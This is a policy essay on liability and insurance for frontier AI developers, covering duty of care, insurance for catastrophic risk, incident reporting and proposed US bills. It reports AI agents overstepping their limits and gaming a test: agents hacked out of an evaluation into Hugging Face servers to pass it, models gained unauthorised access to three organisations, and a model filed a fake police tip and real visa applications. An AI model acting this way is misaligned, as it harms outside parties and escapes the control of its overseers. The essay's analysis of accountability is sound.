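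Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap, but with small policies. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Munich Re sells a policy that pays if a customer's AI system makes more errors than the insurer and customer agreed to expect. These products may suit a hospital that uses a diagnostic model, but the largest would cover a developer for only 0.25 per cent of the $20 billion harm.

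### Why insurers are wary

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three outright, including the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's ability to see what the customer is doing. Claims also vary so much that an average means little. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars over a chatbot's false statement, while Anthropic settled a case for $1.5 billion.

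Many companies use the same few models, so a single defect could hurt all of them at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 10,000 businesses that use one model. A flaw in that model could cost the insurer $100 billion. If it instead sold the model's developer a policy with a $10 billion limit for any one event, the flaw could cost it only $10 billion. The harm to the public would be the same, but the developer's insurer would know in advance the most it could owe. This is a good reason to put liability for the largest AI accidents on developers instead of spreading it among their users. Trout has argued elsewhere for doing this for a narrow class of catastrophes, in return for a limit on what developers owe.

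The shortage may also be temporary. Kenneth Abraham, who studied the insurance crisis of the 1980s, and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. That seems likely for ordinary losses. Their argument is less reassuring about catastrophes, because the new policies are so small and one model's failure can affect customers in every industry.

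The lack of cover hasn't stopped frontier developers from working. OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world with at most $300 million of AI cover, although CSIS argues that many businesses treat an uninsurable activity as a prohibited one. Small firms whose customers insist on proof of insurance have more reason to worry about the lack of cover.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

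Insurance normally weakens a company's incentive to take care because someone else pays for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. According to Trout, insurance can still reduce harm if two conditions hold. Companies must be likely to take too little care without insurance, since otherwise the insurer has nothing to correct, and the insurer must be able and willing to do enough to outweigh the moral hazard. It might pay for safety research, inspect the company, charge less for safer practices, leave the company to pay part of each loss or refuse to cover dangerous projects.

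The safeguard example shows why both steps matter. Suppose courts apply negligence correctly and an insurer charges, for a $20 billion policy, only what it expects to pay in claims.

| Developer's assets | Safeguard bought without insurance? | With a $20 billion policy, if the insurer can't check | With a $20 billion policy, if the insurer checks and adjusts the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | No | No | Yes |
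| $100 billion | Yes | No | Yes |

Insurance can make the poorer developer safer if the insurer checks whether it has installed the $30 million safeguard. A developer with the safeguard owes nothing under negligence, so the insurer will charge it $100 million a year less (0.5% of $20 billion). The richer developer would have bought the safeguard anyway, so insurance can only make it less safe. The policy could limit this effect by making the developer pay the first $7 billion of any claim. The safeguard would then save the developer $35 million a year in expected payments, even if the insurer checked nothing.

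### Why rich developers might still take too little care

Trout was surprised to find that a shortage of assets was not the main problem for the largest developers. If it were the only problem, insurance would do little for companies as rich as Anthropic. Trout therefore looks for other reasons a rich developer might neglect catastrophic risks.

Competition for customers is one reason developers may invest too little in preventing catastrophes. A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts has a better product, but preventing a disaster that probably won't happen this decade wins it few customers. Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after releasing a model, and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey, 70% of machine learning researchers said safety research deserved more priority.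 This evidence is from 2025 or earlier, and the survey measures opinion, so both are weaker evidence of how much each company should spend now.

Another reason is that rivals benefit from safety research without paying for it. Suppose a $50 million project would reduce expected liability by $20 million for each of five developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would save $100 million and so would fund it. A blog post by LawAI makes the same point about houses. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection. An AI disaster comparable to Three Mile Island could also damage the reputation of every developer.

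Managers may also ignore very small probabilities or expect to leave before anything goes wrong. In the example, a manager who stays four years has a 98% chance of leaving before the disaster, even without the safeguard. An insurance premium makes the firm pay for the risk every year.

Trout thinks insurers are better at taking rare disasters seriously because they price risks for a living and regulators test whether they could survive a bad year. European insurers, for instance, have to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. But the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of the $20 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.2%, or one in 500, which is too rare to affect that test. An insurer whose only business was covering this disaster could therefore pass without holding any money for it.

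He also asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and he doubts that their chief executives would behave much differently. This supports his view that lack of money isn't the main problem, but it also casts doubt on his solution, because an executive who isn't moved by the possible loss of $20 billion may not care about a $100 million discount on a premium either. Insurance would then have to work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse cover.

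### A compulsory scheme with one insurer

That power has little effect if developers can operate without insurance, so Trout wants a law that requires it. The law would apply only to a few major developers, and only to catastrophic accidents that ordinary policies exclude. He would leave routine accidents to the market because companies already have good reasons to prevent accidents that annoy their customers.

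He wants the law to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. Competing insurers might cut prices to win business and ask few questions, as some did before the crisis of the 1980s. A single insurer wouldn't lose developers to a more lenient rival. It could also collect information about accidents across the industry and keep most of the benefit of any research it funded.

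The law would bar pure captives, which are insurance companies that insure only the firm that owns them. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some online risks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. CSIS describes a captive as a partition in the owner's balance sheet. It can set money aside for victims, but it brings in no outsider who would lose money if the developer were careless.

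A mutual would bring in such outsiders, but they would be the developer's rivals. As under Friedman's plan for sharing unpaid liabilities, they would have a reason to inspect one another and an opportunity to keep newcomers out. They might also agree on lenient conditions, since strict ones would slow them all down. Trout's proposal would therefore need a regulator to supervise the insurer, and probably some way for a rejected developer to appeal.

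### What nuclear, terrorism and cyber insurance suggest

Trout supports his confidence in insurers with case studies of how they have priced nuclear, terrorism, pandemic and cyber risks. This history only partly supports him, because insurers have usually wanted a government to take the worst losses. American insurers and nuclear operators made clear in the 1950s that private insurance would not be enough, and the response included the nuclear pool. After Irish republican bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and Britain set up Pool Re, a mutual with government support. The US government began backing terrorism insurance in 2002. CSIS groups pandemics with these risks, although the programmes it describes cover only nuclear accidents and terrorism.

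These cases suggest that private insurers can provide a first layer of coverage for a risk they can't cover in full. They are weaker evidence that the insurers priced the risk correctly, since large accidents and attacks were too rare to test their prices.

Cyber insurance has produced far more claims to learn from, but its record is less encouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, 2025), as summarised by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve customers' security. They set shallow requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped to finance more attacks. The market took about 20 years to mature, and by this account it succeeded commercially but never regulated customers' security well.

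Trout's proposal avoids some of these problems. Cyber insurers had to assess thousands of customers while competing with one another, whereas his insurer would have a handful of customers and no competitors, so it could send experts into each company and demand access to unreleased models. The record of cyber insurance is therefore stronger evidence against a broad requirement that lets developers buy a cheap policy from any insurer than against his proposal.

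A monopoly wouldn't solve the problem of learning which precautions to require. Cyber insurers saw frequent breaches and still didn't learn this, or didn't try to. An insurer of AI catastrophes might not see one for decades, so it would have to rely on near misses and tests. Developers have reasons to hide near misses and prepare for tests. AIUC already requires quarterly outside tests of the AI agents it insures, but success with ordinary agent failures won't prove that an insurer can detect a catastrophic one.

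Better data on AI incidents would help whichever side is right about insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised incident reports. A July 2026 report by 37 people, including staff of AIUC, insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, recommends a voluntary and anonymous database, modelled on one that pilots use to report near misses. A CSIS study recommends such a database plus compulsory reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The study also recommends licensed private inspectors for AI, which its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, promotes.

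### Government as the last insurer

Private insurance will probably cover far less than the losses from the largest possible disaster. Trout suggests that the government, which would end up paying anyway, should act openly as the insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums that reflect their risk. Compensation would be pointless after a disaster that killed everyone, but premiums for that risk would still work as a tax on it, and the government could spend the money on safety.

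The industry report from July sketches a layered version in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million and the developers jointly fund a pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS would have the government back both layers. Unlike a private insurer, a government doesn't need to hold capital in advance for a correlated loss, because it can borrow after the disaster.

Whether the government charges for its layer of coverage matters a great deal. Suppose a developer could cause $200 billion of harm, and a $300 million safeguard would cut the yearly chance of that harm from 0.5% to 0.2%. Suppose also that the scheme pays victims whether or not the developer was careless.

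| Layer | Expected yearly claims without the safeguard | Expected yearly claims with the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers, first $500 million | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Developers' pool, next $19.5 billion | $97.5 million | $39 million | $58.5 million |
| Government, remaining $180 billion | $900 million | $360 million | $540 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $400 million | $600 million |

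If the developer pays a risk-based price for all three layers, spending $300 million on the safeguard saves it $600 million a year. If the government's layer is free, the safeguard saves it at most $60 million, so it skips the safeguard. The July report describes a similar problem in the American terrorism insurance programme, which it calls a subsidy that has made policyholders less careful. But to set a premium for the government's layer, officials would have to estimate the risk, and they would have no more experience of AI catastrophes than private insurers do.

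The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe before one happened. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

### What a limit on insurance means for the duty of care

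Whether an AI catastrophe can be insured depends on its size, so a judge should ask about size first when a developer argues that it should owe no duty of care because nobody can insure the risk. A $200 billion disaster may well be uninsurable, but that is no reason to excuse the developer from paying for a $2 billion one, which is within the range of cover that airlines already buy.

At most, the insurance evidence supports capping liability, with public cover above the cap. Insurers would then know the most they could lose, and victims could still collect up to that amount. But the cap should not simply match the insurance on sale today. If the law had capped OpenAI's liability at its reported $300 million of cover, the safeguard in the original example would have saved the company only $1.5 million a year. Developers can also pay from their own money, so liability can far exceed their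 insurance before it ruins them. Mowshowitz found $131 billion in Anthropic's accounts, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported cover.

A no-duty rule would also make insurance less likely to develop. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder legally owes, so a developer that owes strangers nothing has no reason to buy cover for harming them, and no insurer has a reason to inspect the developer for risks to them. Strangers' claims are probably the largest part of the risk to be insured, because developers already limit what most customers can recover. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap its total liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous 12 months. Such a cap doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, but if a court decides the developer owed them no duty, they may recover even less than a customer would.

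## What denying a duty would do to frontier AI developers' incentives

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American courts have few precedents on who pays when an AI agent harms a stranger. Courts would start from the Restatement's presumption that anyone whose conduct risks physical harm owes a duty of care. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because no state court has settled whether software is a product or a service.

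He finds it hard to believe that many judges would deny a duty if a model encouraged a child to kill himself or stole a stranger's property. In an early test involving a remote victim, the estate of a woman killed by her son has sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot endorsed his delusion that she was plotting against him. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own. But a researcher whom Eastland quotes considers it unsettled whether developers have to secure their models against contributing to harm at all.

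A court could also recognise a duty for some kinds of harm and not others, so it helps to look at particular disasters.

### A pathogen, a payment network and a break-in

Suppose a terrorist uses a model's advice to make a virus that sickens thousands of people. Their injuries are physical, so the presumption favours them, but a criminal stands between them and the developer. The Restatement accepts that giving someone else the opportunity to do harm can be careless. But in *Hamilton v. Beretta*, New York's highest court decided that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because there were so many potential claimants.

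In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), an even closer case that Ramakrishnan cites, a builder's employee caught COVID-19 at work and infected his wife, who ended up on a respirator. The California Supreme Court held that employers owe no duty to prevent infections in their workers' households. It feared an enormous number of lawsuits and thought some essential businesses might close. A developer would have a weaker case against a duty than the builder, because its carelessness would have helped start the outbreak rather than just pass on a virus that was already everywhere. Still, a judge who worries about the number of lawsuits can evidently deny a duty even for serious illness.

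Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a payment network for a week. Few people get hurt, but shops lose sales and workers lose shifts. Nearly all of these losses are purely financial, and courts rarely allow claims for them. The arguments for refusing such claims are fairly good, because there is no obvious limit on who could sue, and some of the sales would move to shops that take cash or happen a week later.

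AI agents have already broken into organisations' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to pass the test (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026). They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

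Victims of break-ins like these might have no claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily on finding out what happened. He thinks tort law currently offers the company no remedy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting alone. In the same article, Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This gap is unrelated to the fear of opening the floodgates to claims, since a single hacked company can calculate its own costs.

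The table applies the safeguard example to each case. The total harm is always $20 billion, the shares are invented, and the duty covers only physical injury and property damage. As before, a court compares the safeguard's $30 million cost with the covered harm it would prevent.

| Disaster | Harm the duty covers | Covered harm prevented per year | Careless to skip the safeguard? | Expected yearly liability without it |
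|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | $14 billion | $42 million | Yes | $70 million |
| Payment network shut down | $2 billion | $6 million | No | Nothing |
| Break-ins that destroy data, if data counts as property | $12 billion | $36 million | Yes | $60 million |
| Break-ins that destroy nothing | Nothing | Nothing | No | Nothing |

A limit on duty is most likely to matter in the payment network failure. The ordinary treatment of financial loss would already remove most of the developer's incentive to take care, so a judge wouldn't need to invent a new rule for AI or predict anyone's bankruptcy.

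Ramakrishnan would narrow the gap by giving developers a new duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and he thinks courts could hold them to those promises. He also points out that a developer makes the agent, whereas an employer only hires its staff. In 2023 New York's highest court let a foundation sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded the foundation, although the foundation's loss was purely financial.

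This duty would help a company whose database an agent had entered on its own initiative. It probably wouldn't help if criminals had chosen the target, because Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty not to enable other people's frauds as far too broad. After a week without payments, the developer could therefore be liable for much of the $20 billion or for none of it, depending on whether the model or a person initiated the attack.

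### What developers would still have to lose

Customers could still sue after a no-duty ruling, but their contracts usually limit what they can recover. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers also use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model.

The effect of reputation is harder to measure. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July, and less than four months later investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion, so break-ins on that scale evidently don't ruin a developer. But this is weak evidence of how a disaster would affect one, since nobody was badly hurt and investors may have given the company credit for its candour.

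The maximum state penalties are far below the $30 million that the safeguard costs each year. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

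These laws also mostly hold a developer to its own plan, so a developer could avoid a fine by never promising a safeguard. Even a promise may be hard to enforce. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous, according to Fortune (2026).

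California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The threshold may change. Ziosi and twelve co-authors, including the judge in the gas leak case, expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI rules around the world (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

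The European Union can impose much larger fines, of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion. If the fine came only after a disaster, it would justify spending at most $7.5 million a year on the safeguard (0.5% of $1.5 billion). If regulators could discover the missing safeguard beforehand, a 2% annual chance of the full fine would justify the whole $30 million.

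Small incentives can add up. The next table shows how much each might be worth to a developer deciding whether to buy the safeguard.

| Incentive | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' claims | $1 billion after a disaster, if the developer was careless | $5 million |
| Lost business | $5 billion after any disaster | $15 million |
| California fine | $1 million every year, for breaking its published plan | $1 million |
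| New York fine | $3 million every year, for repeated violations | $3 million |
| EU fine | A 1% chance each year of $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Total | | $39 million |

On these assumptions, the developer buys the safeguard even if it owes strangers no duty of care. A no-duty ruling might therefore do less damage than the earlier calculations implied. But most of the total comes from lost business and the EU fine, which are the least certain items. If both were half as large, the total would fall to $24 million and the developer would skip the safeguard.

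Developers also do things that no law requires. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some training and released some models to selected partners first, and that "neither is stopping". These steps are expensive, so the companies are responding to something besides fines. They may be acting partly out of concern for the public and partly out of fear of lawsuits whose outcome nobody can yet predict. A no-duty ruling would remove that fear, leaving concern for the public, which a company short of money or behind its rivals may find easier to set aside.

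### The incentive not to look

Neither Anthropic nor the organisations its models had hacked knew about the break-ins until the company's own review, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs to find them. Without that review, perhaps nobody would have discovered the break-ins.

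Liability can discourage developers from searching their old test runs for break-ins. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its runs include a break-in that would cost it $100 million in damages. If it searches and discloses what it finds, it expects to pay $50 million. If it doesn't search, and victims discover only one in ten break-ins on their own, it expects to pay $5 million.

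Ramakrishnan thinks this is especially dangerous for AI, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. Makers of medicines and cars face similar temptations, but their regulators can demand tests and disclosures. He doesn't think strict liability would solve the problem, because evidence of a company's guilt would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering.

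Liability can also distort how a developer releases a model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what customers do with it. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone run it), victims of an attack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. The developer may then have a legal reason to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a court can treat that choice as careless.

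One point in favour of a no-duty rule is that a developer could search its records without fear of damages. But it would also have less reason to fix any problems it found, and bad publicity would still discourage it from disclosing them. The public would also lose information that lawsuits can uncover. In lawsuits over suicides, families have alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of one model into a week. A negligence suit gives claimants a reason to investigate such allegations and the legal power to do so, but a judge who finds no duty can end the case before they see any documents.

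Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead impose extra damages on a developer that failed to look for or disclose a harm. In the example, the extra amount would have to be $900 million, nine times the ordinary damages, to make searching as cheap as not searching. He also considers making executives personally liable if they didn't hire independent investigators before a catastrophe.

Another way to encourage reporting is for regulators to go easier on companies that come forward. In October Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models during testing, including a fake tip to the police and 20 incomplete visa applications that a model filed on a real government website when a practice form failed to load. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then warned developers to report incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block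 of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such leniency need not affect victims' own claims.

Ramakrishnan doesn't believe any liability rule is enough on its own. A developer that already owes more than it can pay may take bigger risks, because a very successful new model could save it and another disaster would cost it nothing extra. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, with officials or independent experts checking that they do. In 2024 he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature. He now considers regulation urgent, which makes his defence of negligence more persuasive because he isn't relying on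 negligence to prevent every catastrophe.

### What the bills in Congress would do

Some proposals would make developers liable whether or not they had been careless. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would apply strict liability to an event, or events within a year, that killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, caused $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A payment network would probably qualify as critical infrastructure, so the bill could cover the case negligence law handles worst. Victims of smaller harms could still bring existing claims.

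This is almost the reverse of a no-duty threshold. A careful developer would owe nothing for 99 deaths and full damages for 100. That is odd, but it at least gives the developer a reason to stop an accident from getting worse. The bill would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power would escape it.

Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would likewise hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. One reason for strict liability, which the lawyer Donald Hawthorne gives in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, is that negligence may be a poor fit if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents pose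 to strangers.

Other bills would write a duty of care into federal law. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill includes criminal as well as civil liability and also covers the people who operate AI agents. The bill could give a company like Hugging Face the claim that tort law seems to deny it. A separate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and businesses that deploy AI to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft could leave many general state laws in place.

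The proposal with the most powerful backers is a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The negotiators had not published a text, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, so this proposal is harder to judge.

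The duty's effect depends on who could enforce it and which state laws it would replace. If only the government could enforce it, and it displaced state negligence claims, strangers would lose their right to sue even though the law declared a duty to protect them. If it displaced only laws written specifically for AI, their ordinary negligence claims would survive. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models (DLA Piper, 2026). That description doesn't obviously cover general negligence law, but it might cover a special duty for AI agents like the one Ramakrishnan wants courts to create.

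That draft would replace the state rules with national ones. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), developers would have to follow published safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, or face civil penalties. Audits could catch a missing safeguard before a disaster, while courts award damages only after one. But if the penalties were as small as California's, paying them would still cost a developer less than adding the safeguard.

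### Does the Treasury oppose a liability waiver?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the government should not give AI companies a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). A week later he repeated on television that the government would not act as their liability shield.

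However, the request Bessent was criticising seems to have been much narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked towards voluntary standards. That sounds like permission for rivals to discuss safety without breaking competition law, not immunity from injured people's claims. Bessent's description better fits OpenAI, which had supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

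Opposing a waiver also doesn't guarantee that anyone owes strangers a duty. Duty is mostly a matter of state law, and a state judge can deny one without Congress. Bessent argues that existing liability law is a better way to keep AI safe than new rules. That position makes a no-duty ruling more dangerous, because the ruling would remove the protection the administration offers in place of regulation.

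### The case for limiting liability

In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a partial liability shield for AI developers, which would not have covered recklessness or wilful misconduct. NBC News reported her office's argument that outdated rules discourage innovation by "exposing developers to unbounded legal risk even when trained professionals are using these tools". A doctor who relies on a model's suggestion can check it against the patient's records, which the developer can't do. The argument is reasonable for doctors and lawyers, but it doesn't extend to strangers hurt by an escaped worm, because no professional checks the model's output before it harms them.

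The argument from open release is stronger. Ramakrishnan thinks publishing models with powerful hacking abilities may often be good for society, because defenders can use them to find and fix weaknesses and independent researchers can study them. Attackers may already have similar tools. He argues that as such models become common, a liability rule that ignores these benefits becomes less attractive.

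Suppose publishing a model's weights would cause $50 million a year in losses from extra attacks but help defenders prevent $80 million in losses. The developer would gain $5 million a year from the release. Under strict liability, it would keep the model private if victims could trace the attacks to the model. Under negligence, a court that made no errors would find the release reasonable, so the developer would go ahead. But if courts wrongly held it liable one time in five, it would expect to pay $10 million a year and would keep the model private. Under a no-duty rule, the developer would release the model, but it would also release one that caused $80 million in losses and prevented only $50 million.

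The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a developer that publishes a model's weights strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years, including harm from versions modified by others. That could discourage the open American models that Bessent called for at the same hearing where he rejected a liability exemption. Because attacks are hard to trace, this effect would be weaker, but so would the incentive to take care.

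There is also a case for protecting companies other than developers. Ramakrishnan suggests that some firms elsewhere in the AI supply chain might owe only a duty to avoid gross negligence, and that non-profit safety testers might need complete immunity. The Anthropic break-ins, for example, happened partly because a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, left a test connected to the internet. If testers had to pay for everything a model did after a mistake like that, many might stop testing, much as DuPont stopped selling polymer to implant makers.
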